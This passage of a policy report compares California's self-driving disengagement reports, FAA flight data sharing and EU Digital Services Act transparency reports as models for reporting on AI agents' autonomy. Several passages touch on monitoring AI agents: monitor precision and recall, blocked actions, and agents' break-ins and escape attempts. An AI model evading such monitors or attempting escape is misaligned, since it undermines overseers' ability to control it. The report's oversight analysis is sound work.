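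*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considered going further and setting a maximum disengagement rate as a safety requirement, but pointed out that a company's technology and the threshold at which its cars hand back control can both change within a year. Engineers can still learn from a list of failures when the rate is unstable, but regulators can't fairly use such a rate to license cars.

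The reports also had a democratic purpose. The first ones appeared while Google and the DMV were arguing over whether cars sold to the public should need a licensed driver behind the wheel, according to a news report on Consumer Watchdog's website. How often test drivers took over was directly relevant to that dispute. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog later told Automotive Testing Technology International that crash and disengagement reports "give the public a window into the state of self-driving technology".

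### Why California dropped the requirement

Companies and their lawyers had long wanted a measure other than disengagements. The law firm Fenwick's article *Autonomous vehicle reporting data is driving AV innovation right off the road* describes collision data as useful but the value of disengagement data as "much more questionable". AB 3061, a 2024 California bill, would have extended disengagement reporting to deployed cars, but those cars were still exempt in February 2026.

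The California DMV published draft regulations in August 2024 and a formal proposal in April 2025. The proposal still had a section on disengagement reporting, but the department removed it after companies objected. It accepted the industry's argument that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons and have a weaker connection to safety than other measures. The department adopted the final rules on April 28, 2026.

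This is a good reason not to rank companies by disengagements, but a weaker reason to stop collecting the data, because the old definition, as written, already excluded routine takeovers. The DMV could have clarified that definition and required companies to report miles by road type, but it chose to replace the measure.

| New report | What counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Testing with a driver, and deployment |
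| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and needs retrieval or a human driver, on site or remote | Driverless testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | Speed falls by at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the limit is 35 mph or more | Testing |
| Miles travelled | Miles driven in autonomous mode | Testing and deployment |
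| Crashes | Crashes in California that the federal order covers | Testing and deployment |

The biggest improvement is that most of these duties cover deployed cars. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. The California State Assembly notes that the DMV knew about immobilisations only from social media and the news. Even now, some of those stops might not count as immobilisations, because the definition covers only cars that need a human driver, and a car that waits for ten minutes and then drives on by itself does not need one.

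The braking rule is the most precise. A car that slows at 6 m/s² for half a second loses 3 m/s, which counts, while one that slows at 5.5 m/s² for the same time loses 2.75 m/s, which doesn't. Two analysts with the same sensor data would get the same number, but they wouldn't know whether the car had braked for a child or a plastic bag, so companies must also report the type of object that triggered the braking.

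Companies must still judge what counts as a system failure. If a car misreads a junction and its driver takes over, one company might call this a malfunction while another attributes it to the driver's caution. Companies had 120 days to prepare for the new reports, so the reports were probably not due to begin until late August 2026. The old annual report would have covered the months since December 2025, so there is probably a gap between the end of California's longest series of intervention data and the start of the new reports.

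### Counting crashes instead

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes under a standing order, which it last revised in June 2025. California's new rules adopt the revised order and will keep it in force in the state even if NHTSA withdraws it. In the year before the Assembly's June 2026 paper, companies reported 927 crashes involving self-driving vehicles. Since 2021, they have reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths.

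A crash count depends much less on a company's judgement than an intervention count does, and other drivers, police and insurers often know about the crash too. Judging safety from crash counts still requires knowing how many miles the cars drove. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 self-driving crashes (94%) in California in 2026 up to November 19. But Waymo also runs by far the largest robotaxi service in the state, so its share of crashes is weak evidence of how safely its cars drive.

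A crash also doesn't always mean that the self-driving car was at fault. According to a study that the Assembly cites, 58% of the crashes that companies reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, for which California usually blames the driver behind. But a self-driving car can cause a rear-end collision by braking for no good reason. NHTSA investigated the robotaxi company Cruise over such braking in 2023 and closed the case after a software recall.

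The DMV based its strongest recent action on particular incidents. On November 17, 2026, it banned Waymo from the state's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The department's reason, quoted in Land Line, was that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Waymo's average of 19,234 test miles per disengagement did not indicate this problem. Crash reports might not include it either if a driverless car enters a construction zone and leaves without hitting anything.

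### How driver-assistance systems escaped

The old reports did not cover driver-assistance systems, even those that steer, brake and accelerate by themselves. SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. California's rules start at Level 3, where the system can perform the whole driving task under some conditions. At lower levels, a person must supervise at all times and is legally the driver.

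Companies therefore reported interventions by trained test drivers, but not by ordinary customers using driver assistance. Technology could also move from one category to the other. For example, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024 and now uses their technology to improve Super Cruise, its driver-assistance system for private cars.

The threshold depends on what a system is designed to do, which gives companies a reason to describe a capable system as needing supervision. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) responded by allowing the department to use any relevant information to decide whether a vehicle reaches Level 3. The final rules list demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage as examples.

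AI companies could avoid a reporting duty in the same way. If a law covered only agents that work "without human supervision", a company could call its agent an assistant and tell users to check everything. A better law would cover any product that can take a series of actions without approval, regardless of its terms of service.

### Lessons for agents

The most useful lesson from California is to report activity in the same categories as interventions. If a company reports 500 interruptions of agents that make payments, it should also report how many payment runs those agents completed. Otherwise, a shift from payments to simple file searches could look like an improvement in safety.

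California's old files contained only the events that companies had decided to count. Companies that deploy AI agents could instead report two intervention rates, one for every interruption that software detects and one for those that a reviewer judges necessary to prevent harm. The second rate is more relevant because it leaves out trivial cases, but it depends on opinion and is harder to reproduce. If only the second rate fell, a regulator could ask whether the agents had improved or the reviewers had become more lenient.

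Some parts of California's system would not transfer well to AI agents. Agent companies have no common unit of work comparable to the miles that every car company uses. California's car companies could also describe each disengagement because most had no more than a few hundred a year. Nuro, for example, had 244. Anthropic drew on 500,000 interruptions for a single study, so agent companies would have to describe a random sample instead.

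People also intervene with cars and agents for different reasons. Test drivers are trained employees whose job is to watch the road, and they usually take over because something looks wrong. An agent's users may not be watching at all, and Anthropic's study showed that they sometimes interrupt for reasons other than a mistake. A falling intervention rate is therefore weaker evidence of improvement for an agent than for a test car.

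But regulators of AI agents would find it harder to do without intervention data. California could replace disengagement reports with reports of crashes and stalled cars, which happen on public roads where other people see them. When an agent pays the wrong supplier or deletes a file, it may be months before anyone notices. A user stopping the agent may be one of the few signs of trouble that a company can record at the time.

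## Confidential sharing of flight data in aviation

California published each self-driving car company's interventions. US airlines record their operations in far more detail, but they share the results confidentially with each other and with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). This practice, called flight data monitoring, is the best-developed model for having AI companies report on agents without publishing the figures. It had a serious failure in January 2025, when an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing all 67 people on board, at a place where the data had shown close encounters for years.

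### From the recorder to the pool

An airliner's sensors measure its height, speed, angle and much else throughout a flight. The FAA's *Supporting Statement A*, a 2026 filing on the programme's paperwork, says that a recorder on the aircraft stores the readings and that the airline collects them over a wireless link or by removing the storage device. The filing says software on the ground then converts them into feet, knots and degrees and searches for "events", which are readings outside limits the airline has chosen.

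Suppose an airline defines an approach as unstable if the aircraft descends faster than 1,000 feet per minute when it is less than 1,000 feet above the ground. A plane that descends at 1,300 feet per minute at 600 feet triggers an event, even if it lands smoothly and the pilots consider the approach normal. The software can also show how fast other flights descend at that airport, so analysts can tell whether the crew was hurried or the approach is badly designed.

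The analysts normally don't know who was flying. If they need to ask the pilots what happened, they go through a "gatekeeper", usually a member of the pilots' union, who can identify the crew and speak to them in confidence.

At least once a quarter, the airline reviews the trends with its FAA inspectors. The FAA estimates that preparing these figures takes 30 hours a year, or about $2,100 at the labour cost it assumes. The cost is low because the airline already produces the totals for itself. Running the whole programme costs much more, but an early FAA estimate for a fleet of 50 aircraft put annual costs at $760,000 and savings on fuel, engine maintenance and accidents at $1.65 million.

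Airlines can also send their data to the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, removes identifying details, combines the airlines' data with other sources such as radar and weather records, and gives members dashboards for comparing themselves with other carriers. The Flight Safety Foundation described the early design, in which the data stayed on private network servers and analysts ran queries across all of them.

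Seven airlines joined ASIAS in 2007. By 2024, it had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines. In its filing, the FAA states that contributors account for 99% of operations in US airspace, but it describes ASIAS as 11 years old in the same passage, so the figure probably dates from around 2018.

The pooled data has led to changes in how aircraft fly. At Denver, planes approaching two parallel runways were setting off each other's collision alarms. According to ASIAS, the response was a new approach to one of the runways, offset by three degrees. A single airline could have seen its own alarms but would have found it harder to tell that the layout of the approaches was causing them.

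### The legal bargain

US airlines do not have to monitor their flight data, but international standards and EU law require it for aeroplanes with a maximum take-off weight above 27 tonnes, which includes most airliners. The EU also requires the monitoring to be non-punitive, so monitoring can be mandatory and still protect pilots.

In the United States, airlines can choose whether to join the FAA's scheme for sharing flight data. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) introduced a rule, 14 CFR 13.401, under which the agency will not use an airline's flight data to take enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts. According to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance*, an airline gets this protection only if the agency has approved its programme. In return, an approved airline must give the FAA aggregate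 data.

A second set of rules, Part 193, protects the data from public release. It lets the FAA withhold information requested under freedom of information law if the agency finds, among other things, that companies provided the information voluntarily and that disclosure would discourage them from providing more. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Information as Protected* (2003) applied this protection to flight data.

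The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (August 2025) proposed similar protection, with no end date, for a shared register of safety problems. The protection would not cover crimes, falsified reports or reckless conduct, and the FAA could still release de-identified totals to explain a change in policy. As of December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the FAA has adopted the proposal.

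Part 193 protects only information submitted voluntarily, so a similar law for AI would stop protecting statistics on agents' autonomy once a legislature made reporting them compulsory. Legislators could easily avoid this by protecting compulsory reports too. In aviation, Congress has separately limited the release of data from airlines' safety management systems, including systems that regulations require.

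These rules bind the government, but they don't stop a court from ordering an airline to hand over its own records. After an American Airlines plane crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a judge granted the plaintiffs' request for the airline's safety data, according to AviationPros' *More Protection?*. An AI company that kept detailed agent logs for a confidential pool would face the same risk.

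### Evidence that sharing works

Before the Washington collision, the last US airline crash to kill dozens of people was in February 2009, less than two years after ASIAS admitted its first members. The long gap is encouraging, but aircraft, training and regulation also improved, so it doesn't show how much the pooled data contributed. Even for the Denver approach, a fair test would have to compare alarm rates before and after the change, adjusted for traffic.

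There is better evidence that protection makes people willing to report. Besides recording flights, airlines invite pilots to describe safety problems in writing, without punishment. Pilots filed 16,116 such reports related to Washington's Reagan National Airport between February 2020 and October 2024, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The Army also had a voluntary system for reporting near misses, but its records contained none for that area. In the year before the collision, pilots in the helicopter's brigade filed no hazard reports of any kind.

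The Army's system was also less mature and had few staff, so legal protection may explain only part of this difference. The pilots interviewed by investigators gave no reasons for not using the system.

### Thousands of close encounters

The helicopter was following a charted route along the Potomac River that passed beneath the approach to runway 33. A helicopter flying at the route's maximum height of 200 feet over the eastern shoreline would have been about 75 feet below a plane on a normal approach. Over 13 months, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on that stretch of the route exceeded the 200-foot limit at least once.

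After the accident, ASIAS analysts examined 944,179 commercial operations at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. They counted 15,214 occasions, about 13 a day, when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of those, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

Pilots at this airport routinely agreed to stay clear of aircraft they had in sight. The data doesn't show which encounters involved such an agreement, so the larger number is not a count of near disasters. But 85 very close encounters in 39 months, more than two a month, should have prompted someone to look at the route.

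Nobody had been counting the proximity events. The NTSB's chairwoman, Homendy (2026), explained in her testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, that ASIAS had access to the proximity data but did not actively monitor it. Other organisations also had some of the relevant information.

| Organisation | Data it had | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| FAA's air traffic organisation | Radar data, automatic risk warnings, and reports from controllers and pilots | Did not identify the collision risk |
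| ASIAS | Airlines' flight data and access to the proximity data | Found some risk near bridges farther from the airport |
| PSA Airlines, which operated the airliner | Its own flight data, and ASIAS dashboards that lagged by three to six months | Did not identify a heightened risk |
| US Army | No flight data monitoring for its helicopters, and no membership of ASIAS | Did not know how common close encounters were |
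| Airport controllers' working group | Daily experience of the traffic | Proposed moving or removing the route, and marking danger spots on the chart |

The controllers first proposed changing the route after a near collision in the same area in 2013. Members of the group recalled that senior FAA managers did not explain to them why the agency did not adopt the idea. The FAA also refused to mark the danger spots, because its charting rules reserved "hotspots" for movements on the ground.

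The FAA's automatic system produced 874 risk warnings for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed them largely to check compliance with regulations and classified none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls in that period.

The usual safety indicator was misleading near this airport. It counts how often a system on airliners instructs the pilots to climb or descend because a collision seems likely. The system doesn't give these instructions below 900 feet, and planes crossing the helicopter route were lower than that. The rate near this airport was 13.9 per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, so an official looking for dangerous airports would probably have started elsewhere.

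The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes in the probable cause the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to review the available data and act on recommendations. It lists the lack of effective data sharing as a contributing factor. Helicopter operators, for example, mostly didn't know they were triggering alarms in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

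The NTSB recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them. Publishing one would be a significant departure from confidentiality, since even the NTSB can see the combined proximity data only under an agreement with ASIAS's board. The FAA could do so without breaking any promise to airlines, because it can count encounters from its own radar. Regulators have no equivalent of radar for AI agents and would depend on companies for nearly all their data.

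### Proposals to copy aviation for AI

Several recent proposals for AI draw on aviation, mostly on its incident reporting. An Nvidia executive told Axios that the draft SAFE framework for agent incidents is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others send confidential reports of problems. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), SAFE would be used to look for failures that recur across incidents and to recommend shared security controls.

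In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?*, a pilot who has used NASA's system questions the comparison. He was willing to report his own mistake because NASA has no power to punish and no commercial interest, and because prompt reporting gave him limited immunity. *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, by the technology vendor TinyFish, points out that the SAFE draft leaves the legal rights of regulators and affected parties intact, so a company's own records could be used against it in court. This is a strong objection if reporting is voluntary, but giving companies immunity could leave the victims of a break-in without evidence.

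An opinion article in Independent Australia argues for a register of AI near misses, incidents where a person, a safeguard or luck prevents the full harm. For example, a customer service agent might catch fabricated advice before it reaches a vulnerable person. The register would leave out minor errors. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries to examine when particular design choices suit AI. These choices include whether a regulator should run the system and how to combine mandatory and voluntary reports.

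None of these is a flight data programme for agents. A pilot files a report after noticing a problem, while a flight recorder covers every flight, including those where nobody noticed one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that data in aviation's formal reporting systems supports both aggregate analysis and reviews of single cases.

The Washington figures suggest that written reports can be quite informative. Airline pilots reported about 18 close calls with helicopters a year near the airport, and the radar data contains about 26 of the closest encounters a year. The two counts cover different periods and may not include the same events, but pilots evidently reported much of the danger. Automatic counts would have added the exact locations and made the pattern harder to dismiss as a few anecdotes.

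### How well the comparison holds

The FAA deals with 57 operators that have flight data programmes, whereas thousands of companies can build agents. A pool could start with the few developers whose models run most of those agents, but the average of a small pool reveals much more about each member than an average over 45 airlines does. If two companies of equal size learn that their average intervention rate is 5%, the one with a rate of 3% can work out that its rival's is 7%.

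Each airline sets its own limits for what counts as an event. Airlines can still pool their data because feet and knots are the same on every aircraft, so analysts can apply one limit to all the readings. AI companies could similarly contribute the times of tool calls, approvals and interruptions instead of rates they have already calculated. Analysts could then calculate run length under a single definition, and recalculate earlier figures if the definition changed.

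AI companies' interests are less aligned than airlines'. A crash can make passengers nervous about every airline, and knowing a rival's descent rates doesn't help an airline sell tickets. Details of how agents speed up research might help a competitor, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions from METR's assessment. AI companies share more of an interest in avoiding break-ins by agents, so they would probably agree to pool data on blocked actions and escape attempts sooner than data on productivity.

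The largest difference between aviation and AI is the regulator's power over companies. The FAA's promise not to punish airlines is valuable to them because they need its approval to fly and it can penalise them for violations. Most companies that sell agents need no licence and have few duties to breach, so a regulator has little to offer them in exchange for data. It could instead follow the European approach by making collection compulsory and limiting how officials may use the data.

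A confidential pool also needs someone whose job is to act on what the data show. At Washington, outsiders couldn't see the combined data, and the insiders who raised concerns about safety couldn't make the FAA respond. The rules for a pool of data on AI agents could require its analysts to send any serious warning to the regulator and the companies involved, and require the regulator to publish, within a fixed time, what it did in response.

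## Transparency reports under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law, requires online companies to publish figures about their services. It covers social networks, marketplaces, search engines and other services that carry or find other people's content. Most of the figures concern content moderation, which includes removing posts, limiting their reach and suspending accounts. The DSA is a useful model for statistics on AI agents because competing companies must report in the same format, and because it already requires OpenAI to publish a usage figure for part of ChatGPT.

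### What companies must publish

Most services must report yearly and the largest at least every six months, according to Europalov's *Digitale tjenester i det indre marked*, a Norwegian page that reproduces the preamble to the reporting rules. Small companies are exempt unless their service is among the largest, defined as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Article | Who reports | Main figures | How often |
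|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Most online services, except small companies | Moderation decisions, use of automated tools and their error rates | Yearly |
| 24 | Online platforms and search engines | Average monthly users in the EU | At least every six months |
| 24 | Online platforms | A record of each moderation decision | "Without undue delay" |
| 42 | Services with at least 45 million monthly EU users | The Article 15 figures, plus moderators and error rates by language, and users by country | At least every six months |

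Companies' early reports differed so much in format and in how they added up decisions that researchers struggled to compare them. The European Commission responded with a common template. Its *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* (2024/2835) required companies to start collecting data for the template on July 1, 2025, with the first reports due in early 2026. For the largest services, those reports covered July to December 2025. Smaller companies also had to switch to the template in July 2025, partway through their reporting year, so 2026 is their first full year under it.

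Companies publish the completed template as CSV files, which software can read. They may correct a report or change how they calculate a figure, but they must mark the new version and keep every version public for at least five years. A similar rule for agents would let readers see how much of a change in an intervention rate came from the company redefining "intervention".

The individual records go to the DSA Transparency Database, which the Commission runs. Each record gives the grounds for a decision, the kind of content and whether software was involved, but does not identify the user or the post. *Automated Transparency* (2024), a legal and empirical study by Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, calls the database "revolutionary" compared with transparency reports or audits, because it covers each decision and platforms update it continually. But the study also found that platforms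 tended to cite a breach of their terms of service without specifying which term.

### Two records of the same decisions

Researchers can compare the database with the totals that platforms report, because both should cover the same moderation decisions. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci made this comparison in *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), using all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They found that a "remarkable fraction" of the data was inconsistent, and that X had the most inconsistencies.

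The common template was supposed to help. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) tested eight platforms' first reports using the template, which cover July to December 2025, against 630 million database records from the same platforms. The table shows decisions that platforms made on their own initiative to enforce their terms of service.

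| Platform | Decisions in the database | Decisions in the platform's report | Report total divided by database total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | 0.93 |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million | 1.05 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | 1.09 |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | 1.5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | 27 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | 29 |
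| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | 176 |
| X | None | 20.87 million | – |

Sometimes the database count was higher than the report's. Snapchat's database records include 1,755,538 decisions that followed a user's notice of illegal content, but its report lists 2,961. Snapchat might have treated ordinary complaints as legal notices in one source but not the other, but Trujillo and colleagues couldn't establish the causes from published data. They also couldn't tell which total was more accurate, or detect decisions that a platform had left out of both.

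Platforms also gave inconsistent accounts of their automation. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but didn't mark any database records as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its records as involving no automation, even though it had apparently dealt with almost all of the posts on the day they appeared. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible. The template did not fix these problems, which researchers had already found in the database's early data.

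This suggests that a standard form may not produce comparable figures on agents. "Automated" seems easier to define than "autonomous", and platforms still couldn't apply it consistently to their own decisions. But the inconsistencies are also the best argument for collecting two records, because if YouTube had published only its report, nobody outside the company would have had a reason to question the 29.95 million figure.

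Some platforms also submit records late. X submitted no records on 52 of the 184 days, and its median delay between making a decision and submitting the record was 30.9 days. TikTok's was 17.6 days, while LinkedIn's and Snapchat's were close to zero. Several large platforms report within about a day, so reporting at this scale doesn't seem to require long delays.

### Error rates and staff numbers

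The template includes three measures of how well automated moderation works. Accuracy is the share of all items that the software classifies correctly. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the software catches.

YouTube reported accuracy of 98.92%, precision of 86.35% and recall of 0.15% for user content. If all three describe the same items, then a million items would include about 10,800 that break the rules, and the software would catch about 16 of them. Software that never flagged anything would be almost as accurate. YouTube reported recall of 99.96% for ads, so the low recall for user content may come from a different way of counting rather than software that misses nearly all violations.

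Accuracy would be just as misleading for monitors of AI agents. A monitor could miss every break-in and still be more than 99.99% accurate, because nearly all agent actions are harmless. Recall, the share of harmful actions that a monitor catches, is a better measure, but a company can calculate it only if it has another way to find the harmful actions the monitor missed.

The largest platforms must also give error rates for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of its content. A company that never recorded a category can at best offer a substitute for the breakdown the law requires.

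Staff numbers were also hard to interpret. A moderator who speaks three languages may be counted three times, so adding up the figures for each language can overstate the workforce. X reported more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators who weren't assigned to any language, without explaining what these moderators did.

Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check every report before publication. A simple check would have caught X's staff total and the PDF link that YouTube gave in place of user numbers. It would not have caught the gap between LinkedIn's two totals unless it also checked the database. They also want the Commission to explain terms such as "solely automated" more precisely, which would probably improve comparability more than stricter formatting would.

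### Audits and fines

Article 37 requires an outside auditor to examine each of the largest services every year. An auditor with access to a platform's internal records could work out which of its two totals is right. But the platforms report twice a year, so the same mistake could appear in two reports before an auditor finds it.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. Its first DSA fine was €120 million against X in December 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *Verbraucherschützer* (2026). By the end of August 2026, its DSA fines totaled €870 million, including €550 million against the marketplace AliExpress, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. Several of the Commission's proceedings against major platforms involve alleged transparency failures, but it is unconfirmed whether any fine was for wrong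 figures in a transparency report.

Some of the errors, such as leaving out a required breakdown, would be easy to punish because they clearly violate the instructions. Penalising a platform for its count of automated decisions is much harder when the rules don't make clear what counts as automated. An agent law with vague definitions would be hard to enforce for the same reason, however large its fines.

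### Disputes over user counts

The user count determines which companies face the strictest duties, so companies have gone to court over it. The Commission put the fashion retailer Zalando's count at more than 83 million, while Zalando argued for about 30 million. The figures differ because Zalando both sells its own stock and hosts other sellers, and the DSA's platform rules cover only the hosting.

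Zalando estimated how many people used its marketplace for other sellers from the value of those sellers' sales. But it couldn't tell which visitors had seen those sellers' listings, partly because a product sold by both Zalando and another seller had a single page. The EU's General Court ruled that the Commission could therefore count all of the site's visitors (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal*, 2025). Zalando said it would appeal, arguing that the ruling left the counting method unclear (MLex, *Zalando to challenge EU court ruling upholding VLOP status under DSA*, 2025). The outcome is unconfirmed as of December 2026.

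The adult site Stripchat lost a similar case in October 2026. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes how Stripchat's owner, Technius, started with unique visitors and subtracted 49% for people who looked at one page and left, which gave about 31 million users. The Commission rejected the subtraction because it considered that the visitor count already excluded such people, and it used about 62 million. Technius later recalculated the figure as 37 million, but the court held that a correction made after the decision came too late. Technius can appeal until late December.

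Both companies were below the 45 million threshold by their own method and well above it by the Commission's. The DSA lets the Commission prescribe a method. The Commission hasn't done so, but the court found that the law is still certain enough to apply. Without a prescribed method, some of the reported numbers are odd. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. Trujillo and colleagues counted only 28.5 million possible users, even after adding every Dutch business and the average number of foreign tourists.

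The Zalando ruling suggests a useful default for agent statistics. If a developer can't separate agent runs from ordinary chatbot requests, a regulator could count them all as agent activity until the developer can. The figure would be too high, but the developer would have a good reason to start labelling runs.

Amazon challenged the system more broadly, arguing among other things that the DSA forces companies to disclose an "unlimited" amount of data, some of it confidential. Éditions Francis Lefebvre's *Le Tribunal de l'UE valide les dispositions du DSA* reports that the General Court dismissed the case in November 2025. The court accepted that the duties interfere with companies' rights but found them proportionate, and it did not consider the 45 million threshold arbitrary. US courts, by contrast, have blocked parts of similar American laws as compelled speech.

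### ChatGPT's users in the EU

ChatGPT can search the web, so OpenAI has to publish how many users ChatGPT's search has in the EU, as other search engine providers do. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest figure, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives the first two.

| Period | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
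|---|---|
| Figure as of October 31, 2024 | 11.2 million |
| Six months to March 31, 2025 | 41.3 million |
| Six months to September 30, 2025 | 120.4 million |
| Six months to March 31, 2026 | 159.1 million |
| Six months to September 30, 2026 | 185.6 million |

In late April 2026, the Commission was still assessing whether to designate ChatGPT under the Act, according to *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026). It designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on August 31, eleven months after the end of the first period in which its user figure exceeded 45 million. The Commission gave OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). As of December 2026, the six-monthly reports, risk assessments and audits have yet to begin.

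This shows that a legislature can make an AI company publish a usage figure on a fixed schedule, and that the figure can have consequences. But the user count is a very crude measure, because someone who looks up one football score a month counts as much as someone who has ChatGPT research and book a holiday. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that search users are only some of ChatGPT's EU users, because many conversations don't involve a web search. OpenAI warns against relying on the figure for other purposes.

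User counts may also become less informative as agents do more browsing. Under the DSA's preamble, services should exclude bots from these counts. If a million people send agents to compare prices on a marketplace instead of visiting it themselves, the marketplace's user count should fall even though its traffic might rise. In practice, the marketplace may count many of the agents as people, since most agents don't identify themselves.

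The designation could still lead to better data. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that ChatGPT's chat function may count as a "related system", in which case OpenAI would have to assess its risks too. From January, approved researchers will be able to request internal data to study risks, such as those to elections or minors. They might obtain figures on how often ChatGPT acts without a user's approval if they can link the figures to one of those risks. The database is a less likely source, because the duty to submit individual decisions applies to online platforms and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

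Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* argues that the Commission looks at what a service does rather than what it is called, so other AI assistants that search the web may soon be treated like OpenAI's.

### An illustrative agent report

The table below adapts the DSA's fields to an imaginary coding agent. No law requires such a report, and all the figures are invented.

| DSA field | Agent equivalent | Example entry | Is there an agreed unit? |
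|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting period | The same | July 1 to December 31 | Yes |
| Monthly users, by country | People who start a run, by country | 2 million, including 400,000 in Germany | No. One person may have several accounts, and one account may serve a whole team |
| No equivalent | Completed runs | 10 million | No. A question to the user may or may not end a run |
| No equivalent | Run length | Median 50 seconds; 99.9th percentile 40 minutes | No. It depends on when a run ends and whether waiting counts |
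| Moderation decisions, by type | Tool calls, by type | 180 million that read data; 20 million that change something | Partly. Companies can count tool calls but may sort them differently |
| Decisions, by what prompted them | Interventions, by who or what stepped in | 600,000 by users; 5,000 by the company's monitor | No. Approvals and later corrections may or may not count |
| Share of decisions that were fully automated | Share of changes that no person approved | 60% | No. One approval may cover many changes |
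| Error rates of automated tools | Precision and recall of the monitor | Precision 80%; recall 60% on planted test cases | Partly. The formulas are standard, but "harmful action" is not |
| Moderators, by language | People who review agent activity, by subject | 30 for software; 12 for security | No. Companies could count people or hours |
| Outcome of appeals | Blocked actions that the company later allowed | 450 of 600 appeals | Partly. Some users will rephrase the request instead of appealing |

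Only the reporting period has a fully agreed unit. The most important missing units are those for runs, interventions and approvals, because nearly every rate a regulator might want uses at least one of them. The 600,000 interventions could be six per 100 runs or three per 1,000 tool calls. If the company also counted corrections that users typed afterwards, the total might be many times higher, as it was in the SWE-chat sessions.

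The approval figure could change just as easily depending on how companies count. Suppose a user clicks once to let the agent edit any file in a project, and it makes 50 edits. One company might report 50 approved changes, while another reports one approved change and 49 unapproved ones. A rule could settle this by requiring companies to report individually approved changes separately from those made under a general permission.

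A database of every agent action, like the one for moderation decisions, would be enormous. Anthropic's internal agents alone made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, while the eight largest social media platforms submitted 630 million moderation records in six months. But Anthropic's monitor blocked only a tiny share of its agents' decisions, so companies could realistically submit a record of each blocked action, stripped of personal details. A regulator could check whether the number of records matches the total in the company's report.

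## Privacy risks in publishing aggregate usage data

Removing names from usage data or combining it into totals doesn't always hide whose data it is. Suppose a developer reports that agents in one country made 4,000 tool calls to schedule rocket launches. If only one company there launches rockets, its competitors can tell that it uses agents and how heavily.

Two reports that are harmless separately can also expose a customer when someone subtracts one from the other. For example, a developer might report that agents at 21 banks made 1,250,000 tool calls in a quarter, of which staff refused 25,000. A state report for the same quarter omits one bank and lists 1,190,000 calls and 22,000 refusals. The omitted bank's agents therefore made 60,000 calls, and its staff refused 5% of them, compared with under 2% at the other banks.

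A single aggregate figure can reveal what individuals did, without subtracting one figure from another. If a company reports that its four-person accounts team approved every payment its agents proposed, readers know that none of the four rejected a payment.

### Minimum group sizes

The simplest defence is to publish nothing about small groups. Anthropic's Clio, the tool behind many of the company's published findings, has a model summarise each conversation without private details, then groups similar summaries. It discards groups with too few accounts or conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024, *Clio*). A model then describes each remaining group, and another check removes descriptions that contain private information. The process costs only about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

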